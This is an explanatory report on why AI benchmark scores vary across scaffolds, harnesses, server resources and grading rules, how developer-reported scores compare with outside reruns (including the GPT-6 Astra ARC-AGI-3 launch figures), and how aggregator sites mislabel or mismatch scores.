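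**Server resources.** Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's servers shut a task down as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's servers allowed short bursts above it.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model in the same scaffold with six levels of resources. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit. As the limit rose to three times the recommended resources, crashes fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score barely changed. Beyond that point, crashes fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the model could use methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. In one statistics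 task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of standard software packages. With tight limits, they run out of memory before they write any code, while a model that implements the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

How much the settings change a score depends on the test. On SWE-bench problems, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agent tests unless the settings are public and match. It studied only Claude models in detail but expects similar results for others.

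In response, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set resources for version 4.0 at levels that no longer affect the result, and they gave every task eight hours. They also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because solutions were public. Testers can now tell from the version number what to do with old results. If the first digit changes, they have to rerun the test. If the second changes, they only have to regrade the old runs, and if the third changes, the old scores remain valid. By this rule, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores from Anthropic's June launch can't be compared with scores on version 4.0.

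### When only the grading changes

Masters and colleagues isolated the effect of grading by taking stored model outputs from public archives and grading the same outputs under different rules that testers already use.

| Benchmark | What changed | Largest difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short programs | Details of how the harness reads the code | 0.6 points |
| GPQA, science questions | How the harness finds the answer | 1.0 |
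| BrowseComp, web research | Fixed rules or an AI judge | 4.2 |
| tau-bench, customer service | Checking the final database or the model's actions | 16.9 |
| MLE-bench, machine-learning contests | Passing means beating the median or winning gold | 20.9 |

Results on simple tests hardly changed. The large differences appeared on tests where a run has many steps and the grader has to decide which of them count. On tau-bench, one grader checks whether the customer's records are right at the end, while another checks whether the model took the expected actions. Switching between them reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MLE-bench, the pass rate was 34.2% under the easier rule and 13.3% under the harder one, which requires a gold medal. That difference is less surprising because gold is a higher standard, but a reader who sees only "pass rate" can't tell which rule was used.

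Scores also depend on how failed runs are counted. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o delivered no solution for 50 of the 500 problems in a scaffold called SWE-agent, and for four in another called Agentless. Agentless led by 15.6 points when the missing solutions counted as failures and by 13.3 when they were excluded. Masters and colleagues also examined the code of 50 popular projects for testing or training models and found that none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score.

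The same paper lists 37 cases in which two conventions give different results or make the same label mean different things. Of these, 22 concern success rates, nine concern costs or token counts, and six concern time. In one case, two accounting methods counted 260,421 and 130,213 tokens for the same request. Only five of the 37 cases compare identical outputs or requests, and 12 show that a shared label has two definitions without necessarily measuring the effect. The list shows that such discrepancies exist in many places, but not how often they affect a typical score.

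### Two reasonable setups, two different winners

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in the same four scaffolds, and also tested Claude and GPT in their makers' own tools. One of the three benchmarks was Terminal-Bench 4, limited to the 63 tasks that don't need a high-end graphics processor. The table shows how many of those tasks Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra solved.

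| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 (57.1%) | 31 (49.2%) | Claude, by 7.9 points |
| openJiuwen | 26 (41.3%) | 34 (54.0%) | GPT, by 12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 (34.9%) | 33 (52.4%) | GPT, by 17.5 |
| PI | 19 (30.2%) | 38 (60.3%) | GPT, by 30.2 |
| Maker's own (Claude Code, Codex) | 31 (49.2%) | 35 (55.6%) | GPT, by 6.3 |

OpenHands and PI are both defensible choices. OpenHands is an open platform for models from many companies, and PI is deliberately minimal, with four tools for reading, writing and editing files and running commands. Li and colleagues requested high effort throughout and kept the scaffolds' default settings almost unchanged. An evaluator using only OpenHands would have ranked Claude first, while one using only PI would have ranked GPT first by a wide margin.

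Part of the explanation may be that PI sets no time limit on commands, so one that hangs can block the whole run. The other scaffolds stop a hanging command by default, and the model can then try something else. GPT-6 Astra set its own limit on more than half of its commands, which protects it. Li and colleagues didn't change one feature at a time, so their results don't show how much of Claude's drop the missing time limit accounts for.

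The evidence for GPT's lead in PI is stronger than the evidence for Claude's lead in OpenHands. Each model attempted each task once per scaffold. The standard errors given here use the usual formula for each score and treat the two scores as independent. GPT leads by 30.2 points in PI, with a standard error of about 8, which chance is very unlikely to produce. Claude leads by 7.9 points in OpenHands, with a standard error of about 9, so that lead could easily be chance. The gap between the models shifted by 38 points from one scaffold to the other, about three times the standard error of that shift, so the scaffold clearly changes how the two models compare. Li and colleagues published all 6,204 runs, so others can make a more exact comparison task by task.

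*When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports reversals between scaffolds, but they don't always happen. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on AI research tasks in Claude Code, in each maker's own scaffold and in an open-source one. The models ranked in the same order each time. When scored on the best of three attempts, no model's score changed by more than 0.035 between scaffolds.

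Whether models keep their order when the scaffold changes probably depends on how close they are in strength. Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model, but they limit this claim to long tasks and models of similar strength. Li and colleagues' results on Terminal-Bench 4 suggest that the limit is necessary. The five models' averages over the four shared scaffolds range from 7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 54% for GPT-6 Astra, while the scaffolds' averages over the five models range only from 28% to 35%. No scaffold in the study would have put DeepSeek V4 Pro near the top, but the choice of scaffold could change the order of Claude and GPT.

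### Why more tasks don't settle it

A larger benchmark reduces chance error but can't remove the effect of the scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put this into a formula. They define reliability as the share of the variation between models' scores that would remain with new tasks and new scaffolds:

reliability = V_models / ( V_models + V_tasks / T + V_fit / S + V_rest / (T × S) )

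Here T is the number of tasks and S the number of scaffolds. V_models measures how much the models differ overall, V_tasks how much some models suit particular tasks, and V_fit how much some models suit particular scaffolds. V_rest is everything else. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain T but doesn't change V_fit / S. If V_fit is as large as V_models and the tester uses one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5, however many tasks there are. With four scaffolds, the limit rises to 1 / (1 + ¼), or 0.8.

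Hardy and colleagues applied this approach to 22 agent benchmarks and about 31,000 runs. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark, and unlimited extra tasks would have raised it by at most 0.1. For ranking models on varied agent work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped more, raising the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

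Many of these benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates of V_fit are rough. Even so, the difference between ranking systems and ranking models is large. A score for "GPT-6 Astra in Codex" can be quite a dependable measure of that product but a much less dependable measure of GPT-6 Astra itself.

### A standard scaffold, or the best one for each model?

The argument for a standard scaffold is that it makes models comparable. Zhang and colleagues cite Grok 4, which scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in xAI's own scaffold. If the higher score were compared with rivals' scores from a standard scaffold, Grok 4 would get credit for the work of xAI's engineers. Epoch AI considers a simple shared scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, and warns that adapting the scaffold to each model tempts testers to tune it to the benchmark.

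Even a standard scaffold favors some models over others. OpenHands ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action. This ended 55 runs in Li and colleagues' study, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had repeatedly sent an editing command without the text to insert. Kimi K3 avoided this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing. It scored 28.6% on Terminal-Bench 4 there, compared with 11.1% in OpenHands. The lower score reflects a real weakness but understates what the model can do with suitable tools.

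One argument for giving each model its best scaffold is that buyers of a programming agent will use it with the tools that come with it. Another is that anyone judging whether a model has crossed a risk threshold needs to know what it can do with good tools, since someone misusing the model will not choose poor ones.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* applies this argument to METR's time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The post argues that much of the recent progress came from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR misses it by testing models in other scaffolds. It recommends testing models in both kinds of scaffold. METR tested part of this claim in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) and found that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did no better in their makers'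 tools than in METR's default scaffolds. This shows that a simple scaffold doesn't always understate a model's ability, but the test covered only two models and one kind of measurement, so the results could differ for later models.

It is also hard to know which scaffold is best. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the three benchmarks but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex didn't give GPT-6 Astra its highest score on any of them. A developer could try several scaffolds and publish the best result, but this has the same flaw as printing the best five rows out of 20. On a test with 63 tasks, the highest-scoring of five equally good scaffolds will beat their average by several points by chance. *Harness-Bench* (2026) avoids this by choosing a scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and measuring the gain on another.

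Zhang and colleagues accept comparisons that test all models in one named scaffold or every model in every scaffold (a full grid). The grid is more informative but can be expensive. At the prices in Li and colleagues' study, running GPT-6 Astra once through the 63 tasks cost about $290 in PI and $1,260 in DeepSeek Harness. A grid multiplies such costs by the number of models, scaffolds and repeat runs.

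A cheaper compromise is to publish two scores for each model, one from a shared scaffold and one from a scaffold the developer chose before the test. The shared scaffold makes it easier to compare models, and the developer's scaffold better shows what each model can do. Each score needs the name and version of its scaffold next to it. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page already lists results by combination of model and agent software, because the software can change the result.

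## Do labs' own scores hold up when others run the test?

Nobody knows whether most published scores would hold up if others ran the test, because only one organization has reported a result. By 4 June 2026, Reuel and colleagues had collected 101,955 results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. These results cover 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% of which have results from only one organization.

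When only one party reports a result, it is usually an outsider. On the project's live site in November, Reuel and colleagues classed 92% of results as third-party and 8% as first-party. Many of these outsiders tested a model on a benchmark for which its developer had published no score to check. Only 180 model-benchmark pairs in the June collection had both a developer's score and an outsider's. If developers also accounted for about 8% of results in June, they had reported roughly 4,000 scores, and outsiders had also reported scores for 4% to 5% of those.

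Outsiders who want to rerun a test often lack the settings. In June, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting, usually the temperature or the limit on output length. For agent tests, Reuel and colleagues also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, but no result included either. In the 180 pairs with both a developer's score and an outsider's, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them on average. The collection method may explain part of that gap. The results come from harness records, leaderboards and volunteers, so a setting that a developer mentions deep in a system card may never reach the database.

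### How often do reporters disagree?

Reuel and colleagues found that when several organizations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). They also give a much lower figure, 7.2%, which is the share of disagreements among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, or roughly 65 of about 900. Since only 181 groups of scores were comparable, most of the 900 pairs probably had no two scores on the same metric. Those pairs count as showing no disagreement, so the 7.2% doesn't mean that reporters agreed on the other 92.8%.

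The 51.9% figure has problems too. The 5% threshold is the same for every test, even though a difference of two questions exceeds it on a 30-question test. Some comparisons may also involve different tests or models. In a sample of 200 benchmark names, the project's matching software identified the right benchmark 77.4% of the time. One of the largest gaps is for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Hugging Face reported 20.9%, and the evaluator Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 to 90 billion parameters, so the two organizations may well have tested different ones.

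Third parties that report a score haven't always run the test themselves. GPT-5's reported scores on MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9%, and the lowest comes from LLM Stats, an aggregator.

By November, the live site had 134,652 results, counting each metric separately, up from 50,461 in June. The share with a missing setting had fallen to 78%, and the rate of disagreement between reporters had fallen to 21%. Because the collection almost tripled, these declines may come mostly from the kind of results that were added, so they don't show that developers became more open or more accurate.

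The cases with several reporters are also not a random sample. Outsiders prefer well-known models and public benchmarks, and they can't rerun a company's private tests. GPT-5 alone has 213 results from 19 organizations. This selection probably makes agreement look more common than it is, because popular public tests have fairly standard setups. But people are also more likely to check surprising scores, which makes disagreement look more common. Neither 21% nor 51.9% is therefore a good estimate of how often a typical self-reported score would fail a rerun.

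### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

A comparison by Epoch AI avoids some of these problems because it uses one benchmark and one evaluator. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond scores with its own. The models came out between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
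|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had inflated their scores by using majority voting.

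The comparison could only have detected fairly large gaps, because a difference had to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count. That threshold was 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 points for Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, so a developer could have added 3 points to its score without failing the test. Mistral had not reported a GPQA result, so for one of the eight published scores Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

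Of the seven scores that developers published, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference is 1.1 points. If each side were equally likely to get the higher score, developers would get it at least six times out of seven about 6% of the time. The average difference has a standard error of about 1.0 point, so it could be due to chance.

Both sides used the same 198 questions, so a stricter test can count only the variation between runs. If that variation is about half as large as Epoch AI's standard errors, as in the rough estimate based on Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, the test could detect gaps of 2.5 to 3.7 points, and all eight models would still pass. The average difference of 1.1 points would have a standard error of about 0.6, making it borderline significant. Developers may gain slightly by publishing results from their best settings, but a point is too little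 to affect most decisions.

Newer models show similar agreement on this benchmark. OpenAI reports 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis got 96.1% and 96.3% at two effort levels. But scores this close to 100% have little room to differ.

### Two older scores that didn't hold up

Epoch AI's comparison includes only one model per developer, so it leaves out a known disagreement on the same benchmark. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. The gap is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Epoch AI believes the two tests used different settings, but it couldn't identify the cause because testers often don't report their prompt and temperature.

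In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. The public version of o3 solved about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had probably let the model use more computing power in its own test, and Epoch AI had updated the problem set since the announcement. The version of o3 that OpenAI released was also different from the one it had announced. The original score may therefore have been correct for a model that customers never got to use.

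### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. In the benchmark's standard setup, Astra scored 62.7%.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players. ARC Prize, the non-profit that created the benchmark, keeps some of the games private and uses them to test frontier models.

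ARC Prize ran both Astra tests itself and reported the scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model tracks earlier moves through whatever notes it keeps. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the developer built for its model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. An outside tester therefore confirmed the 99.9% under one harness and got 62.7% under the other, so the lower score is not a failed attempt to reproduce the higher one.

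| Effort level | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Adapter's lead in points | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
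| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. It also cost less to run at every effort level. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again before each move, so it costs more to run and makes more mistakes.

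OpenAI chose the highest of the six adapter scores, in line with a note under its table that scores are "the maximum at any effort". The six scores average 98.3% and don't rise steadily with effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the last point or so of the top score may be luck. Its testing policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every Astra run in the table cost more.

The draft that OpenAI gave journalists before the launch had a score of 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's adapter result at maximum effort. OpenAI's post had 99.9% both on launch day and on 5 September. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI first used the maximum-effort result and then switched to the best one.

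The more serious problem is the comparison with other models. In its launch table, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". The footnote doesn't mention that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, or that Sol's score came from that harness. With both models in the standard harness, Astra's lead over Sol is about 55 points, rather than 92. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, and admits that the site's own launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8%.

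OpenAI already knew how much these settings mattered. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the same two changes raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. That figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's, because the public and private games differ in difficulty. But it suggests that Astra is far ahead of Sol in both harnesses, so the launch table exaggerated a real improvement.

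Each setup has a reasonable argument for it. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so the adapter score is closer to what customers get. ARC Prize keeps its shared interface partly because it thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. ARC Prize has promised to report both results from now on, with clear labels.

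Readers will need the labels to compare older and newer models. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Astra's adapter result, 99.95%. It lists Opus 5 at 30.16%, a score from July, before ARC Prize began reporting adapter results. Several later models have scores close to Astra's, including GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Someone who compared these scores without checking the harness could conclude that AI had become three times as good at these games in about six weeks.

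### The scores that changed after the launch

OpenAI also changed several other scores on launch day. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the post for the magazine Fortune. OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it and put it back later that afternoon. The company blamed the withdrawal on a software bug, then on an internet outage, and later told Forlini that it couldn't disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the benchmark scores.

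The last column below comes from OpenAI's post as it stood on 5 September, and the other columns come from Forlini's account.

| Score | 3 Sept., 2:23 p.m. | 3 Sept., about 5:20 p.m. | 4 Sept., evening | 5 Sept. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
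| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83.0% |
| Sol, recent-vulnerabilities version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

By 5 September, all five scores had returned to their original values. The 83% for Fable 5.1 on 4 September may have been another temporary change, or Forlini may have read Sol's score by mistake. A few smaller changes lasted. Astra's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. Overall, the 5 September table was slightly more favorable to Anthropic than the first version.

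This makes it less likely that OpenAI set out to inflate Astra's lead, and the higher ExploitBench score for Sol narrowed that lead while it was posted. But the timing helped Astra, because many readers couldn't open the post until late afternoon, when the page showed Astra with half its original hallucination rate and Fable 5.1 almost 10 points lower in mathematics. Anyone who copied the table that evening got numbers that OpenAI soon abandoned.

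OpenAI explained that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the scaffold and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the final hours before a launch because the model and the settings are still changing.

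Noise could account for some of the FrontierMath changes. The percentages fit a test with 41 problems (40 out of 41 is 97.6%, Astra's score), so each problem would be worth 2.4 points. Fable 5.1's drop from 87.8% to 78% would be four problems. The Japanese version of OpenAI's post lists the older Claude Fable 5 at 90.2% on this test, and the English version lists it at 87.8%, a difference of one problem.

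The hallucination rate is harder to explain this way. A change of 2.2 points is small on most benchmarks, but here it was half of Astra's score. The test is internal, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether 2% or 4.2% is right. Anka Reuel, a lead author on *Evaluation Cards*, and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and doesn't even give the number of test items. They suspect that developers rerun tests under different conditions to get the highest possible score.

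OpenAI has given two explanations for Sol's ExploitBench scores, and they disagree on whether 5.5% or 11.5% is the better guide for customers. The test asks models to attack 20 recently discovered flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. OpenAI told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. In a footnote on 5 September, it said that the 5.5% was an artifact of a 300-turn limit that real customers wouldn't face, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra scored 39.0%, which is about seven times Sol's lower score and a little over three times its higher one.

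### Is Astra the best programmer?

OpenAI also claimed in the post that Astra is "the best model for software engineering to date". Two outside evaluators had data relevant to this claim.

*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Astra scored 67 on an index of programming agents, about the same as Opus 5 and Fable 5 and three points behind Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a similar gap on Epoch AI's software-engineering index, where Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. The gap on Epoch AI's index could be chance, because its uncertainty ranges are usually wide, but both evaluators rank Fable 5.1 above Astra.

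OpenAI's own table only partly supports the claim. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and by 6.7 points on DeepSWE, another programming test. But on Artificial Analysis' programming index, also in the table, Opus 5 and Fable 5 score slightly higher than Astra and the entry for Fable 5.1 is blank, so a reader could have questioned the claim without running any tests.

The evaluators disagree about Astra's overall rank. Lee puts it first on Epoch AI's general index, with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164. Artificial Analysis gives it 61 on its general index, tied with Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. Each index combines a different set of benchmarks, so both rankings can be correct. OpenAI included the Artificial Analysis figures in its table even though Astra ranks behind three Claude models in them.

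### Why multiple-choice scores agree more often

On GPQA Diamond, the prompt and the grading rules seem to make little difference to a recent model's score, so an outsider who has to guess the developer's settings should still get a similar score. Someone rerunning an agent test also has to match the scaffold, the servers and the grader, any of which can shift the score by several points.

Small differences can also add up over a long task. Suppose a worse setup lowers a model's chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%. The score falls by 2 points on a test with one step per question, but on a task with 50 steps that all have to go right, the chance of success falls from 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, to 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the effect is usually smaller, but a harness that discards the model's reasoning causes problems at every step.

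Agent scores can agree when the setups are similar. OpenAI reports 57.9% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Li and colleagues got 55.6% in OpenAI's Codex. For Opus 5, OpenAI's table lists 52.6%, and Li and colleagues got 49.2% in Claude Code. This is only a rough check, because they left out the tasks that need a high-end graphics processor and each of their scores has a standard error of about 6 points. Still, the gaps of 2 to 3 points are small compared with how much Opus 5's score varied across five scaffolds, from 30.2% to 57.1%.

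The 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that a multiple-choice format doesn't guarantee agreement, but there is some further evidence in the corpus that it makes agreement more likely. On MMLU-Pro, which is also multiple-choice, 166 models had results from at least two organizations, and the scores of six (3.6%) differed by more than the 5% threshold. Across all benchmarks, the figure was 7.2%. Both percentages are probably too low because they include models without comparable scores, so the difference between them is only suggestive.

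Agent tests are also the least likely to have results from outsiders. According to Reuel and colleagues, only the developer had reported a result in 15.1% of cases on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. To check one of these scores, an outsider has to reconstruct the setup from whatever the developer published. If the new score is 10 points lower, the outsider may be unable to tell whether the developer's score or the reconstruction was wrong.

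## How do aggregator sites fill the gaps, and what goes wrong?

Most people compare models on a website that puts many of them in one table, rather than by rerunning tests or reading system cards. Published scores fill only a small part of such a table. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which filled 10.3% of the cells. A site can run the missing tests, leave the cells empty, estimate the scores or copy them from somewhere else.

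### What the sites do

Artificial Analysis and Vals AI run the tests themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the company's prompts, settings and grading rules. If a request to a model fails, the software retries it up to 30 times, and a person reviews any question that fails every time. The company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

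The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 59 benchmarks. According to its page about the index, Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' own scores for 14. The last group consists mostly of old tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, which became too easy for leading models years ago, so developers' scores probably have little effect on how today's models rank.

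The aggregator site AI Stats copies benchmark scores. In June 2026 it listed 116 scores for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions. It labelled every score as self-reported and usually added a link to the source and a short note, such as "With tools".

Other compilers merge results into a ranking. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks 85 models by Artificial Analysis' index and cross-references that ranking with its own score. Newsletter writer Doroshenko combines many benchmarks into chess-style Elo ratings for 1,064 model entries.

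### One score traced to its source

AI Stats listed the same HLE score, 64.5%, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both entries had the note "With tools; starred row in Anthropic's launch table".

Anthropic published that table as an image. The Decoder reproduced it and explained in a caption that the stars mark values where Fable 5 scores slightly lower than Mythos 5 because of fallbacks. In a fallback, Fable's safety filter blocks a request and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The starred rows therefore seem to have shown only the higher score for both models. This would explain why The Decoder credited Fable 5 with Mythos 5's 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro.

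In the system card, Anthropic lists the 64.5% under Mythos 5 and puts a dash under Fable 5. The card's HLE section describes tests of Mythos 5 only, with and without tools such as web search. So the card has no HLE measurement for Fable 5, and AI Stats had labelled Mythos 5's score as Fable 5's self-reported result. AI Stats recorded that the row had a star but not what the star meant.

Anthropic later published separate scores for Fable 5 in its launch table for Fable 5.1. Vellum's copy of the table lists 63.8% with tools and 57.8% without. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the HLE questions in Artificial Analysis' test and scored 53%.

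| HLE score listed for Fable 5 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 64.5% | Mythos 5 with tools, in Anthropic's test |
| 63.8% | Fable 5 with tools, in Anthropic's test |
| 57.8% | Fable 5 without tools, in Anthropic's test |
| 53% | Fable 5 in Artificial Analysis' test, with Opus 4.8 answering refused questions |

The copied score was therefore 0.7 points too high, about the difference that fallbacks to Opus 4.8 would cause. Opus 4.8 scored 57.9% with tools, 6.6 points below Mythos 5. If it answered 9% of the questions, the expected loss would be 0.09 × 6.6, or about 0.6 points. This estimate assumes that both companies' tests had the same refusal rate and that the refused questions were of typical difficulty.

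An error of 0.7 points on HLE matters little, but the same shortcut can cause larger errors on other tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, and Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5. Anthropic says that in cybersecurity, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 performs far better than either.

R&D World handled the gap better. Its table has an asterisk in place of Fable 5's HLE score, and a note explains that the two models share the same weights and differ when a safety filter intervenes. The note also says the scores otherwise "effectively" match. That is a slightly stronger claim than the card makes for HLE, but readers can at least see that Fable 5 has no HLE score of its own.

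AI Stats also ranked an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, above Mythos 5, with 64.7%. The lead was 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance because the standard error on 2,500 questions is about one point. The two models also ran under different conditions. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of notes on the test, records that Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens and compress its earlier work to make room for more. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to 1 million tokens without compression.

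### How copying goes wrong

Rankings usually sort by score alone, even when the test conditions are listed beside it. GPT-5.5 scored 52.2% on HLE with tools and 41.4% without, yet AI Stats ranked all such results together. In that list, Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model, scored 17.2% with web search, just behind an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 17.8% without tools. This problem is common in developers' scores, and Lin and Lin found conflicting test conditions within 38 of their benchmarks.

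Matching models by name causes stranger errors. For 42 of its 116 HLE scores, AI Stats had no result for the model itself and used one from a model with a related name, which it called an alias. It listed Veo 3.1 Lite, a video generator, at 16% on this written exam, and Gemini Embedding 2, which turns content into lists of numbers for search software, at 17.8%. It listed GPT-5 Pro, from August 2025, at 39.8%, using the score of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released seven months later.

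AI Stats disclosed each alias in its notes, so a careful reader could discount those scores. But it still labelled all 42 as self-reported, and anyone who downloads the scores without the notes gets a table that lists an exam score for a video generator.

Benchmarks also change while their names stay much the same. Epoch AI reports that 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 had errors, and it now treats the old and new versions as separate benchmarks. If a site listed scores from both as "FrontierMath", some of the newer models' apparent improvement would come from the corrected problems.

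Some figures circulate before they are final. For example, a site that copied OpenAI's draft for journalists would have listed GPT-6 Astra at 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 instead of the published 99.9%. Leaked tables carry the same risk, and a developer may never correct a document it didn't publish.

Several copies of one result can look like independent confirmation. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic reports 28.6% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, and explains that Artificial Analysis ran the test. An aggregator site that collected scores from both companies would show the developer and an outside evaluator agreeing exactly, even though both scores came from the same run.

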